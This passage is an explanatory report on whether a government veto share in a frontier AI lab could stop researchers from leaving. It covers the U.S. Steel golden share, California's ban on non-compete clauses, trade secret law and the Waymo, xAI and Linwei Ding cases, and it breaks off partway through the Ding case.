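# Researchers who leave AI labs and the limits of a government veto share

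## What a government veto share controls, and why a resignation falls outside it

A golden share, also called a special share, gives a government the right to veto certain named decisions of a company, whatever its economic stake. Governments began using golden shares when they privatised state-owned firms in the 1980s and 1990s. According to Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, they sometimes kept a share with a veto over strategic decisions and left daily management to the new private owners. The veto usually covers a change of control, the disposal of key assets, a move of the headquarters or legal home abroad, and the winding up of the company.

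In 2026 American politicians began to argue over public stakes in frontier AI developers, the companies (often called labs) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A government with a veto share in such a company could stop the sale of its data centres and its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. But part of a lab's value is what its researchers know, and the veto would not stop them from resigning.

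### The U.S. Steel share

The US government obtained its first golden share in June 2025, in return for letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the United States Steel Corporation for nearly $15 billion. President Biden had blocked the purchase that January, after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign takeovers for national security risks. President Trump ordered a new review and then approved the deal on conditions. The golden share is a single share of preferred stock (S&P Global, 2025). According to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, it carries no economic interest, never expires, and lets the government appoint one director and veto certain business decisions.

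The vetoes are in U.S. Steel's charter, in a clause that Techdirt reprinted. It begins "The Corporation shall not" and lists ten kinds of act that require the government's written consent. Without that consent, U.S. Steel may not change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, move its legal home out of the country, or cut or delay the investment that Nippon Steel promised. It also needs consent to close, idle or sell its Granite City works in Illinois before June 2027, or any other plant before June 2035, except for temporary stoppages and emergencies. Other items cover prices, sourcing, trade cases, aid from the Japanese government, purchases of American competitors and changes to the charter itself. One item concerns staff, and requires consent for any cut to base salaries before June 2030. Any act without the required consent is void from the start.

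While Donald Trump is president, he or his designee gives consent, and at any other time the Treasury and Commerce departments do. The Associated Press reported this arrangement from the company's filings in *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025). In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump later named William Kimmitt, a Commerce official, as his designee and a lawyer from the same department as the government's director. The letter cites a sixth version of the charter, but the clause Techdirt reprinted comes from the fifth, so some of the wording may have changed.

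The clause covers relocation and the disposal of plants, but it does not separately list a sale of the whole company or a winding up. A merger needs consent only if it would indirectly bring about one of the ten acts. A winding up would close the plants and so fall under the ban on closures until 2035. The national security agreement behind the charter may contain further restrictions, but it is not public. The Congressional Research Service's *Nippon Steel's Acquisition of U.S. Steel* (2026) relays Nippon Steel's own summary of that agreement, in which the president must also consent to any transfer of jobs or production capacity out of the United States.

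The government has already used the veto. In September 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would close the Granite City works, which employed eight hundred people. The administration refused to allow it, and the company was still complying when the *Harvard Law Review* comment appeared. The government could block the closure because closing a plant is a company decision, but nothing in the ten items would have stopped any of the eight hundred workers from resigning.

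The U.S. Steel share rests on Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive review foreign acquisitions and attach conditions to them. The *Harvard Law Review* comment argues that courts would have little room to overturn such conditions, and adds that the government can obtain a golden share only if the company agrees. Nippon Steel agreed because it wanted the deal. An American AI lab with no foreign buyer has no approval to seek under Section 721, so the government would need some other bargain or a new law to obtain a share in it.

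### The 2026 proposals for stakes in AI developers

Public debate has tended to treat golden shares and ordinary shareholdings as the same thing. R Street, a think tank that opposes government ownership of AI companies, uses "golden share" for any partial equity stake. An ordinary stake gives its holder a portion of the profits and, if the stock carries votes, a proportional share of the votes. The U.S. Steel share gives the government only the director and the vetoes, with no profits. By contrast, the government owns about 9.9% of the common stock of Intel, the chipmaker, and has no seat on its board.

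OpenAI's reported offer looks more like the Intel holding. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued the stake at roughly $42.6 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that every leading American lab contribute the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. The talks were at an early stage, and any deal might need an act of Congress. The reported terms do not include voting rights. If the stock did carry votes, a 5% stake could not block anything without other shareholders' support.

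Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* specifies that this would be voting stock. Sanders wrote that the government would also have equal representation on each board, as MeriTalk's *Sanders to Introduce Bill Creating AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* reported. In most American companies, a merger, a sale of substantially all the assets or a dissolution needs more than half of the votes, so a fund with half of them could block each of these. Those powers are most of what a special share provides, and the fund would have them without a list of named vetoes.

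The bill would also have the side effect of making stock, one of the main tools for keeping researchers, much more expensive to grant. A company that issued new shares, including shares for employees, would have to cede half of them to the government, so it would have to issue $2 million in stock to give a researcher $1 million. This effect is probably hypothetical for now, because TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, drawing on Agence France-Presse, gives the bill virtually no chance of passing.

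The argument inside the administration has mostly been about money. TAG24 relays a report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put any AI equity into savings accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Neither plan depends on voting rights. Trump told *TIME* "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, hoped the government would not take stakes, BOL News reported in September in *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes in AI*. On 5 November 2026, Wu (2026) still described both the Sanders bill and the OpenAI offer as proposals in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*.

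As of early November 2026, there is no public sign that any government holds a veto share in an American frontier developer. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) lists investors from the United Arab Emirates in OpenAI's latest round and describes Humain, a Saudi AI company, as a significant minority shareholder in Elon Musk's xAI. It reports no veto for either, though large investors sometimes obtain consent rights in private contracts. The closest case is ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok and trains its own large models. Critics often say that Beijing holds a golden share in ByteDance, but Techdirt notes TikTok's reply that the share applies only to the subsidiary behind Douyin, the Chinese version of the app.

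### Why a resignation escapes the veto

Even if a government held such a share in a lab, with every veto on the usual list, it would have power only over acts of the company. The U.S. Steel clause, for example, lists things the corporation may not do without consent and makes them void if it does them anyway. This sanction works because a company acts only through its own decisions, and a decision that breaches the charter has no legal effect.

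A resignation is an act of the employee. The researcher gives notice, and the contract ends when the notice period runs out, whether or not the employer agrees. The board passes no resolution, and the company transfers and signs nothing, so there is no corporate act for the government to veto or for a court to declare void. If the government vetoed a foreign buyer's bid for the lab, the veto would not stop the buyer from offering jobs to the lab's researchers the next day.

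Even if the government pressed the company to enforce its researchers' contracts, courts would not order the researchers to keep working. The classic English case is *Lumley v Wagner* (1852). Johanna Wagner, a German soprano, had agreed to sing for three months at Benjamin Lumley's theatre in London and nowhere else without his permission, but a rival manager then offered her more money. The Lord Chancellor, Lord St Leonards, held that he could not make her sing for Lumley. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 now forbids courts to order an employee to work. American courts also refuse to order people to perform personal services they have promised, a refusal supported by the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude.

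The Lord Chancellor did, however, bar Wagner from breaking her promise to Lumley that she would sing for nobody else. Pennsylvania's highest court did much the same in 1902 to Napoleon Lajoie, a baseball star who had left his Philadelphia club for a crosstown rival. Lajoie then moved to a team in Cleveland, where the order had no force, and stayed away when his new team played in Philadelphia. So a court may sometimes keep a leaver from working for a rival, if the leaver promised not to and local law will enforce the promise. That promise is made to the employer, though, and gives the government no claim as a shareholder.

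A veto could cover some company decisions connected to a departure, because they need the company's signature. For example, the company might release a researcher early from a promise not to compete, or license its technology to a firm that has just hired half of its staff. Whether a government should ask for such vetoes, or for positive undertakings about staff, is a separate question. Expanding the list of decisions subject to veto would not let the government block the resignation itself.

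### What a leaver takes, and whom a rule binds

People who leave a lab may take files, secrets they remember, and general skill. Files, such as source code, documents and model weights, are the simplest case because copying them leaves traces and the owner can demand them back. A remembered secret might be the mix of data that made a model better at mathematics, or the knowledge that a promising method failed after months of expensive trials. General skill is what a researcher would bring to any employer, such as the ability to tell when a training run (the long computation that produces a model) is going wrong.

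Trade secret law covers the first two. A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It can be in a file or in someone's memory, but proving that a former employee used something from memory is much harder than finding a copied folder. Workers may use their general skill in a new job, and the English Court of Appeal distinguished such skill from trade secrets in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), where a sales manager had left to set up a rival business and several colleagues followed him. The court let him use what he remembered of customers, routes and prices because none of it was a trade secret.

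Much of the skill is also tacit knowledge, which is skill and judgement that a person has not written down and often could not write down in full. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". How much of a lab's capability is tacit is an empirical question. Tacit knowledge also makes it harder to separate secrets from skill. A researcher cannot be made to forget that a method failed, and will avoid it in the next job, perhaps without any thought of using a secret.

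Employers commonly use two methods to delay a departing employee's move to a rival. A non-compete clause is a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. Under garden leave, a departing employee stays employed and paid but does no work and may not join another employer until the period ends. The person keeps everything they know, but the employer relies on some of it going out of date before they start the new job.

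A special share binds the company, while other measures for dealing with departures can bind the researcher or the new employer. A non-compete clause binds the researcher, as does a rule that people with sensitive knowledge must get official permission to go abroad. Trade secret law binds the researcher and also a new employer that knowingly uses what the researcher brought. A review of mass hiring as if it were a takeover would fall mainly on the new employer. Whom a rule binds determines who can breach it and whom a government can hold to account. A government that acts through a shareholding alone therefore gets promises only from the company. For those promises to bind a researcher, the company has to write them into the employment contract, and the researcher has to sign it in a place where the courts will enforce it.

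## The case for free movement: California's ban on non-compete clauses

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google and Meta do much of their AI research just south of the city. California courts will not enforce a researcher's promise not to join a rival. Defenders of this rule think that people's skills belong to them, and that knowledge spreads faster through an industry when people move between companies.

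In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023), California legislators credited the ban on non-competes with "fueling competition, entrepreneurship, innovation, job and wage growth" and called the freedom to change jobs "paramount to competitive business interests". They appealed to two decades of research but named no study. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 699*, lists a life-sciences company, an association of employment lawyers and several law professors in support, and no opponents.

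### The statute and the courts

California's ban on non-compete clauses is section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which voids any contract term that keeps a person from working in a "lawful profession, trade, or business". In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), Ronald Gilson, a law professor at Stanford and Columbia, traced the wording to David Dudley Field, a New York lawyer whose draft civil code New York never enacted. California had inherited a muddle of Spanish, Mexican and English law and needed a code quickly, so in 1872 it adopted Field's without explaining why, including this provision, which was not designed for a technology industry.

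Courts in most other states enforce a non-compete if it is reasonable in length and area. Some federal judges thought California also allowed narrow restraints, until the California Supreme Court rejected that view in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008). Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had promised not to serve certain clients for eighteen months after leaving. When the firm broke up in 2002, a buyer of part of its tax practice offered him a job. Andersen would release him from the promise only if he gave up his legal claims against it. He refused, lost the offer and sued.

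Andersen argued that "restrain" in the statute meant "prohibit", so the statute voided only contracts that shut someone out of a profession altogether (Kachmar, 2008). The court disagreed. Justice Ming Chin wrote that legislators could have limited the statute to unreasonable restraints if they had wanted to, Rizo reported for Legal Newsline. An employer who merely uses an unenforceable non-compete may be liable for interfering with the employee's prospects, according to Proskauer's *Noncompetes Are D.O.A. In Calif* (2008).

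Employers kept putting the clauses in contracts anyway, presumably because many employees did not know they were void. Two laws in force since January 2024 target this practice. SB 699 makes a void non-compete unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed", forbids employers to try to enforce one, and lets workers sue for damages and legal fees. The California Legislature's *AB 1076* makes it unlawful to include such a clause in an employment contract. By 14 February 2024, employers also had to write to current staff, and to anyone they had employed after 1 January 2022, to tell them that their non-competes were void (California Workplace Law Blog, *New California Law Makes Non-Compete Agreements Unlawful, Not Just Void*, 2023). Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software vendor, puts the penalty at up to $2,500 per violation.

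The main exception to the ban covers people who sell a business. A founder who sells all of her shares in a start-up to a lab can validly promise the buyer not to compete with the business she sold. A lab cannot so easily apply the exception to an ordinary researcher who holds some stock. In *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984), a medical group had required a doctor to buy 9% of its stock and to promise not to compete once he sold it back. A California appeal court treated the purchase as a sham and refused to enforce the promise. Labs pay researchers heavily in stock, so this case would be an obstacle to a lab that tried to use the exception to get around section 16600.

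### Gilson's argument

Gilson wanted to explain why Silicon Valley had pulled ahead of Route 128, the cluster of computer companies outside Boston. Both regions had strong universities and generous military research money. AnnaLee Saxenian, whose history of the two regions he relied on, had attributed the difference to culture. Californian engineers changed jobs freely, while engineers around Boston expected to spend their careers at one firm. Gilson accepted her description but thought the cultures differed because Massachusetts already enforced non-competes and California did not.

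Gilson's argument starts from tacit knowledge, the skill needed to make a published discovery work. The discovery reaches everyone at once, but the skill spreads mainly when people change employers. If engineers move often, each firm loses some of its knowledge and gains some from its neighbours, and Gilson believed that in Silicon Valley the gains outweighed the losses. A single firm, however, does best by tying down its own engineers while hiring everybody else's. Since every firm has the same incentive, all of them would write non-competes and end up worse off. Section 16600 took that option away from every firm at once. Early Silicon Valley employers did sue people who left, but they gave up largely because they kept losing.

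Massachusetts and California both protected trade secrets, but Gilson argued that non-competes were the important difference. Trade secret suits against former employees are slow and costly, he reasoned, and the line between a secret and a person's general skill is blurred. A non-compete avoids these problems by keeping the person away from competitors until the knowledge is out of date, which takes a year or two in a fast-moving industry. Between February 1994 and July 1996, Massachusetts judges ruled on ten requests for preliminary injunctions to enforce non-competes and granted eight. Alan Hyde, another legal scholar, argued that the important difference was instead California's weak enforcement of trade secrets. Gilson replied that California's trade secret statute was, if anything, more generous to employers than the model law that most states follow.

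The evidence is one comparison between two regions that differed in many other ways. Gilson added that firms that disliked the rule could have moved their research to another state, but few had. He also cited the drug company Novartis, which had just chosen La Jolla in California for a $250 million genomics institute, though he called this "casual empiricism". He did not recommend that other states copy the rule without looking at their own industries, because weaker protection also gives firms less reason to invest in new ideas. Economists have since measured the effects of non-competes more carefully.

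The history of the AI labs fits the theory. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, a few miles away. A non-compete of the usual length would have kept them out of the field for a year or two, at a time when few other people knew how to train very large language models. People who welcome a second strong lab will count this in favour of section 16600, while those who worry about a race between labs may count it against.

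A government with a veto share would worry about researchers leaving for foreign labs, which Gilson's argument does not address. The gains he describes depend on firms being near each other, since a firm that loses an engineer this year may hire one from its neighbour the next. A researcher who leaves San Francisco for a lab in Beijing takes knowledge out of the district, and little is likely to come back. Free movement to foreign labs therefore needs a separate defence from free movement between American ones, but section 16600 treats them alike and voids a promise not to work for either.

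### Inevitable disclosure

Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a court may keep someone out of a new job if it finds that they could not do it without using their old employer's secrets. In the best-known case, *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a manager who knew Pepsi's plans for its sports drink went to work for the maker of Gatorade. He had signed no non-compete, but a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him out of the job for several months, reasoning that he could hardly plan against Pepsi while ignoring what he knew of its strategy.

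Gilson saw the doctrine of inevitable disclosure as a threat to California's rule. His example was an engineer's knowledge of which methods fail, which is as hard to leave behind in AI research as in manufacturing. If courts could grant an injunction because a researcher would inevitably use such knowledge, a lab could keep almost any senior researcher from joining a competitor. Dogan and Slater (2023) likewise warned in *The Long Shadow of Inevitable Disclosure* that legislators who focus on contracts may overlook this other way of keeping employees from competitors.

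California's courts closed that route in 2002. Douglas Whyte, a senior sales executive at the lock maker Schlage, had joined its competitor Kwikset, and Schlage asked for an order to stop him. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company*, the California Court of Appeal rejected the doctrine because it "creates an after-the-fact covenant not to compete". WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law* takes from the judgment that the doctrine would bind the employee to a restriction he had never agreed to or been paid for. Schlage could still sue if Whyte actually used its secrets, and a California lab can sue a researcher on the same grounds.

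### Why the labs cannot agree among themselves

Companies that cannot bind their staff with non-competes might instead agree not to recruit from each other, as Silicon Valley companies did in the 2000s. In September 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to cold-call each other's employees. The agreements were mostly understandings between senior executives. In 2007, for instance, Steve Jobs of Apple complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, about a recruiter who had approached an Apple engineer, and Google dismissed the recruiter.

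The companies settled with the department and promised to stop. Their employees then brought a class action, arguing that the agreements had held down pay. Judge Lucy Koh rejected a first settlement of $324.5 million with Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe as too low, and in 2015 approved one of $415 million. The class had about 64,000 members.

The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and companies compete for workers as well as customers. A no-hire agreement may be legal if it is limited to what a real joint project requires, but a general pact among frontier labs not to hire each other's researchers would probably be illegal, even if the labs sincerely thought it made AI safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids endangered the public.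 The court held that it is for Congress to decide whether competition is good in a particular industry.

### The failed federal ban and the other states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer law, tried to impose a rule similar to California's nationwide. In April 2024 it adopted a regulation banning nearly all new non-competes and cancelling existing ones, except those of senior executives. Ryan, a tax services firm in Texas, sued. In August 2024, about two weeks before the ban was to take effect, Judge Ada Brown set it aside nationwide, holding that Congress had not given the commission power to make substantive rules about unfair competition. The commission appealed, but dropped the appeal under new leadership in September 2025. It still challenges particular non-competes case by case.

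Non-competes therefore remain a state matter, and the states have moved in different directions. Minnesota banned new non-competes in 2023, joining North Dakota and Oklahoma, and Massachusetts now limits them (Hesni, 2021). A Florida law in force since July 2025 instead lets employers hold people who earn more than twice the county's average wage to a non-compete of up to four years, and courts must ordinarily grant an injunction when the employer asks for one. AI researchers would easily meet the pay threshold.

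Unlike California, Texas allows some non-competes. An employer can make a non-compete binding by promising an employee confidential information and then providing it, according to the Texas Workforce Commission's *Conflict of Interest, Trade Secrets, Non-Competition Agreements*. AI labs give researchers confidential information from the first week, so a lab in Austin could meet that condition through its ordinary work.

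### A non-compete covenant in a special share

If a government obtained a special share in a San Francisco lab, and its terms required the company to hold senior researchers to a one-year non-compete, the company could not comply without breaking state law. Including the clause would be unlawful under AB 1076, and a researcher could sue under SB 699 and recover legal fees. No California court would enforce the clause. The share's requirement might also be void, since AB 1076 extends section 16600 to contracts to which the restrained person is not a party, though no court seems to have considered how that applies to a term in a government's shareholding. A veto over early releases from non-competes would also be useless, because the company would have no valid non-competes to release anyone from.

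State law gives way to federal law, but a term in a company's charter is not federal law just because the federal government, as a shareholder, asked for it. The government would have a better argument if its share came out of a foreign takeover review, as its share in U.S. Steel did, because a federal statute authorises the conditions set in such a review. But those conditions bind the parties to the transaction, and the researchers are not parties. The Supreme Court has occasionally let the government's own contracts override state law where that law conflicts with a strong federal interest. The government could try that argument here, with no assurance of winning.

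The covenant would have more effect on staff in Texas or Florida, at least until they moved to California. The result might then depend on which court ruled first. Gilson describes a manager named Sickles, who left a New England manufacturer and set up a competing business in California after lawyers advised him that the state did not recognise non-competes. His old employer won an order in New Hampshire that held him to his non-compete for three years. SB 699 was meant to help people in his position, but it has not stopped courts elsewhere from enforcing non-competes against people who move to California. In September 2024 a federal appeals court in Boston applied Massachusetts law to Michael Hermalyn, who had left the betting company DraftKings for a rival's Los Angeles office. The court upheld an order barring him from competing anywhere in the United States, including California, for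 a year.

California employers still have one narrow way to keep people from working elsewhere. Section 16600 deals with what happens after a job ends, so a company can sign someone to a fixed term and ask a court to bar them from other jobs until it expires. State law limits this to people with special or unusual skills, sets a minimum for their pay and caps the term at seven years. Film studios used such contracts to hold on to actors. Most lab researchers have no fixed term, so labs would have to persuade them to give up the right to leave at any time.

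Congress could override section 16600 if it did so clearly. It could make non-competes at frontier labs enforceable "notwithstanding any state law", though companies would still have to write them and researchers would have to sign them. Or it could forbid certain moves directly. So far Congress has deferred to states like California. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue over stolen secrets in federal court. But it forbids judges to block someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows, or to issue orders that conflict with a state's law protecting the right to work in a lawful profession.

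## The case for punishing theft, not job changes: Waymo, xAI and the Google engineer

Many lawyers and regulators think the law on departing researchers should go no further than trade secret statutes such as the Defend Trade Secrets Act. They think a researcher should be free to join any lab at any time, including the closest competitor, and should face legal trouble only for taking or using something that belongs to the old employer.

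The Federal Trade Commission relied on this view when it adopted its ban on non-competes in 2024. It argued that employers did not need the clauses because trade secret law and confidentiality agreements already protected their information, and cited an estimate that more than 95% of workers with a non-compete had also signed a confidentiality agreement. A non-compete restrains everyone who leaves, including the great majority who would take nothing. A law against theft does not burden those people, provided that companies and prosecutors bring only well-founded cases.

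Gilson objected that trade secret suits are slow and costly, and that judges struggle to tell a secret from a person's general skill. A government worried about the spread of AI capability can also object that punishing a thief does not bring the knowledge back. The federal court in San Francisco has heard three disputes that test these objections. Waymo, the self-driving car company, sued Uber, xAI sued a former engineer and then OpenAI, and the government prosecuted a Google engineer who planned to build AI supercomputers in China.

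### What an owner or a prosecutor must prove

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must first show that the information was a trade secret, including that it protected the information with measures such as access limits and confidentiality agreements. The owner must then show misappropriation, which means acquiring, disclosing or using a secret that the person knew, or had reason to know, was obtained improperly. Improper means include theft, bribery, breaching a duty of secrecy and persuading someone else to breach one. It is lawful to work out the secret independently or by taking a product apart.

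An owner who wins can get an injunction and damages, and a judge may award up to twice that amount on top if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. California and most other states have similar statutes.

Sarah Tishler, a trade secret litigator, described the test more strictly in comments that her firm, Beck Reed Riden, reposted in February 2026. She said a company suing a competitor must show that the competitor "actually received and used" the secrets. The statute does not always require use, because knowingly acquiring a stolen secret is enough. But without evidence of use, a company will have trouble proving damages, and may have trouble proving that the competitor ever received the secret.

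The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes the theft of trade secrets a federal crime. Section 1832 covers ordinary commercial theft. Prosecutors must prove that a person knowingly took, copied or passed on a trade secret to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison for each count. Section 1831 covers economic espionage and carries up to fifteen years in prison and a $5 million fine. Prosecutors don't have to prove harm to the owner, but they must prove that the person intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls or sponsors, and not just a private company abroad.

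Neither crime requires that the secret reach anyone. Copying a file with the necessary intent is enough, and so is an attempt. Prosecutors can therefore act directly against the researcher before a competitor has gained anything. A government doesn't need a share in the lab to do this, but it needs the lab's help, since the evidence usually comes from the company's logs and engineers.

### Waymo v. Uber

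Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo in 2016. In December 2015 he downloaded about 14,000 files from the project's design server to his work laptop. They included circuit board designs for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. He copied files to an external drive and then wiped the laptop. In January 2016 he resigned without notice and started Otto, a self-driving truck company, with several former colleagues. That August, Uber agreed to buy Otto for stock that the press valued at $680 million and put Levandowski in charge of its self-driving work.

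In December 2016 a parts supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked much like Waymo's. Waymo sued two months later and presented the server logs of Levandowski's downloads. Levandowski invoked his right against self-incrimination and refused to hand over the files. In May 2017 Judge William Alsup found strong evidence that he had taken them, and that Uber had known or should have known. The judge let Uber's programme continue but ordered the company to keep Levandowski away from lidar and to do what it could to get the files back. Uber fired him when he would not cooperate.

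Waymo started with a list of more than a hundred alleged secrets and took eight to trial. Uber denied that any of the downloaded files had reached its computers, and Waymo never found them there. Shortly before the trial, Alsup asked Waymo's lawyers whether an engineer was supposed to have a lobotomy before starting a new job.

The trial opened on 5 February 2018, and the companies settled on its fifth day. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its stock, worth about $245 million at the valuation they agreed on, and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information in its vehicles. Uber's chief executive expressed regret but maintained that no secrets had entered its technology. No jury decided whether that was true. In November 2019 Uber told investors that an independent expert had found problems in its self-driving software, and that it might have to redesign some of it or pay Waymo for a licence.

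The criminal case took longer. Alsup had referred the matter to prosecutors in May 2017, and a grand jury indicted Levandowski on 33 counts in August 2019. In March 2020 he pleaded guilty to one count, over a document that tracked the project's progress. Alsup sentenced him that August to eighteen months in prison, with about $756,000 in restitution and a $95,000 fine, but delayed the prison term until the pandemic eased. Trump pardoned Levandowski, who had not yet gone to prison, in the last hours of his first term in January 2021.

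Waymo's case depended on the downloaded files. Without them, Waymo could have complained only that an engineer had joined a competitor, that colleagues had gone with him and that one drawing resembled its own. California law allows engineers to change jobs in that way. Google won about $179 million from Levandowski in a separate arbitration over breaches of his employment agreements, but that claim concerned his conduct while he was an employee, including recruiting colleagues for his own company.

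The settlement also shows that an owner and a government can want different things from a lawsuit. Waymo accepted stock in a competitor as compensation, which gave it a small interest in that competitor's success. A government worried about the spread of a dangerous capability would have wanted to contain the knowledge, which a payment in stock does not do.

### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

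Xuechen Li joined xAI in early 2024 and was one of about twenty early engineers on its Grok model. In July 2025 he resigned to take a job at OpenAI. According to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025), xAI alleges that he sold nearly $7 million of his shares that summer and copied confidential documents to a personal system on the day he could access the last of the cash, three days before he resigned. xAI also alleges that he renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying, signed a false statement that he had kept nothing, and later admitted the theft in his own handwriting. Li denies wrongdoing.

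xAI sued him on 28 August 2025, and five days later Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order. Li had three working days to surrender his devices and online accounts so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), he could take no generative AI role at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion. Until then he could not even discuss generative AI with their staff.

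A California court temporarily kept a researcher out of his field, which looks a lot like a non-compete. Unlike a non-compete, the bar depended on the files. It would end once they were gone, and would expire on 7 October anyway unless the court or the parties extended it. However, xAI decided when it was satisfied that the files were gone, and it had an incentive to delay.

Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue some kind of order, but worried that complying could incriminate his client, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The FBI was investigating the same allegations. Tishler pointed out that if Li refused to answer questions, xAI could ask the court to draw the worst conclusion, and if he answered, prosecutors could use his answers. OpenAI says Li never worked there, and xAI's suit against him was still going in June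 2026, Konduparty (2026) reported. No public ruling has settled whether he stole anything.

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI staff to obtain source code and training methods. OpenAI's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), replied that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received or used any secret, and that xAI's case rested on inevitable disclosure, which California courts reject.

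Judge Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026. At that stage of a case, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. Eight xAI employees had all left for OpenAI at around the same time. Lin accepted that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", but found no allegation that OpenAI had encouraged them to steal, or that they had used stolen material once they worked there. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*.

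xAI then asked for a six-month pause to gather more evidence. Lin refused, because a company should investigate before it sues. OpenAI had described the request as an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the amended complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI had used the interview to draw out xAI's secrets. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time without permission to amend. She wrote that asking a candidate about previous work is "a routine part of the hiring process" and does not by itself suggest that the recruiter wanted anything secret (order excerpted in MLex, *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI*,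 2026). She also found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI's staff knew Li was disclosing confidential information. If asking such questions were enough for a claim, she added, an employer could face a lawsuit whenever it asked an applicant about past work (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

This reasoning protects people who change jobs. If Lin had ruled the other way, every interview with a competitor's researcher would have carried a legal risk, and cautious labs might have stopped holding such interviews. That would have restored some of the effect of a non-compete, even though nobody had signed one.

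The ruling also leaves a gap, though, because an interview is a good way to pass on knowledge without copying a file. A candidate who explains why his team abandoned one training method for another has told the interviewer something useful, and the interviewer's company is fairly safe if it did not ask for secrets or know it was hearing one. Lin limited her statement to cases "without more", so a recruiter who asked for the exact recipe of an unreleased model, or accepted slides marked confidential, could still face liability. But the old employer would have to find out what happened in an interview it did not attend.

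If the case had gone further, xAI would have needed to prove that OpenAI used what Li allegedly took. Tishler's firm, Beck Reed Riden, expected this to be very hard in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. An expert can compare two pieces of source code line by line. A stolen training method is harder to trace because its effects are spread across billions of numbers in the finished model, and a competitor could plausibly have found the same method on its own. The best evidence would be the new employer's internal messages and training logs, which can disappear. In *WeRide v. Huang*, a dispute between two self-driving companies, the defendants deleted emails and wiped laptops so extensively that in 2020 the judge decided the case against them as a penalty.

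### United States v. Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres that train its AI models. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the number of pages containing trade secrets at more than two thousand. Those pages described Google's custom AI chips and the software that lets the chips communicate and makes thousands of them work as a single supercomputer.

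While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to Mint, prosecutors alleged that an intern used Ding's Google badge while he was in China to make it look as if he was at the office.

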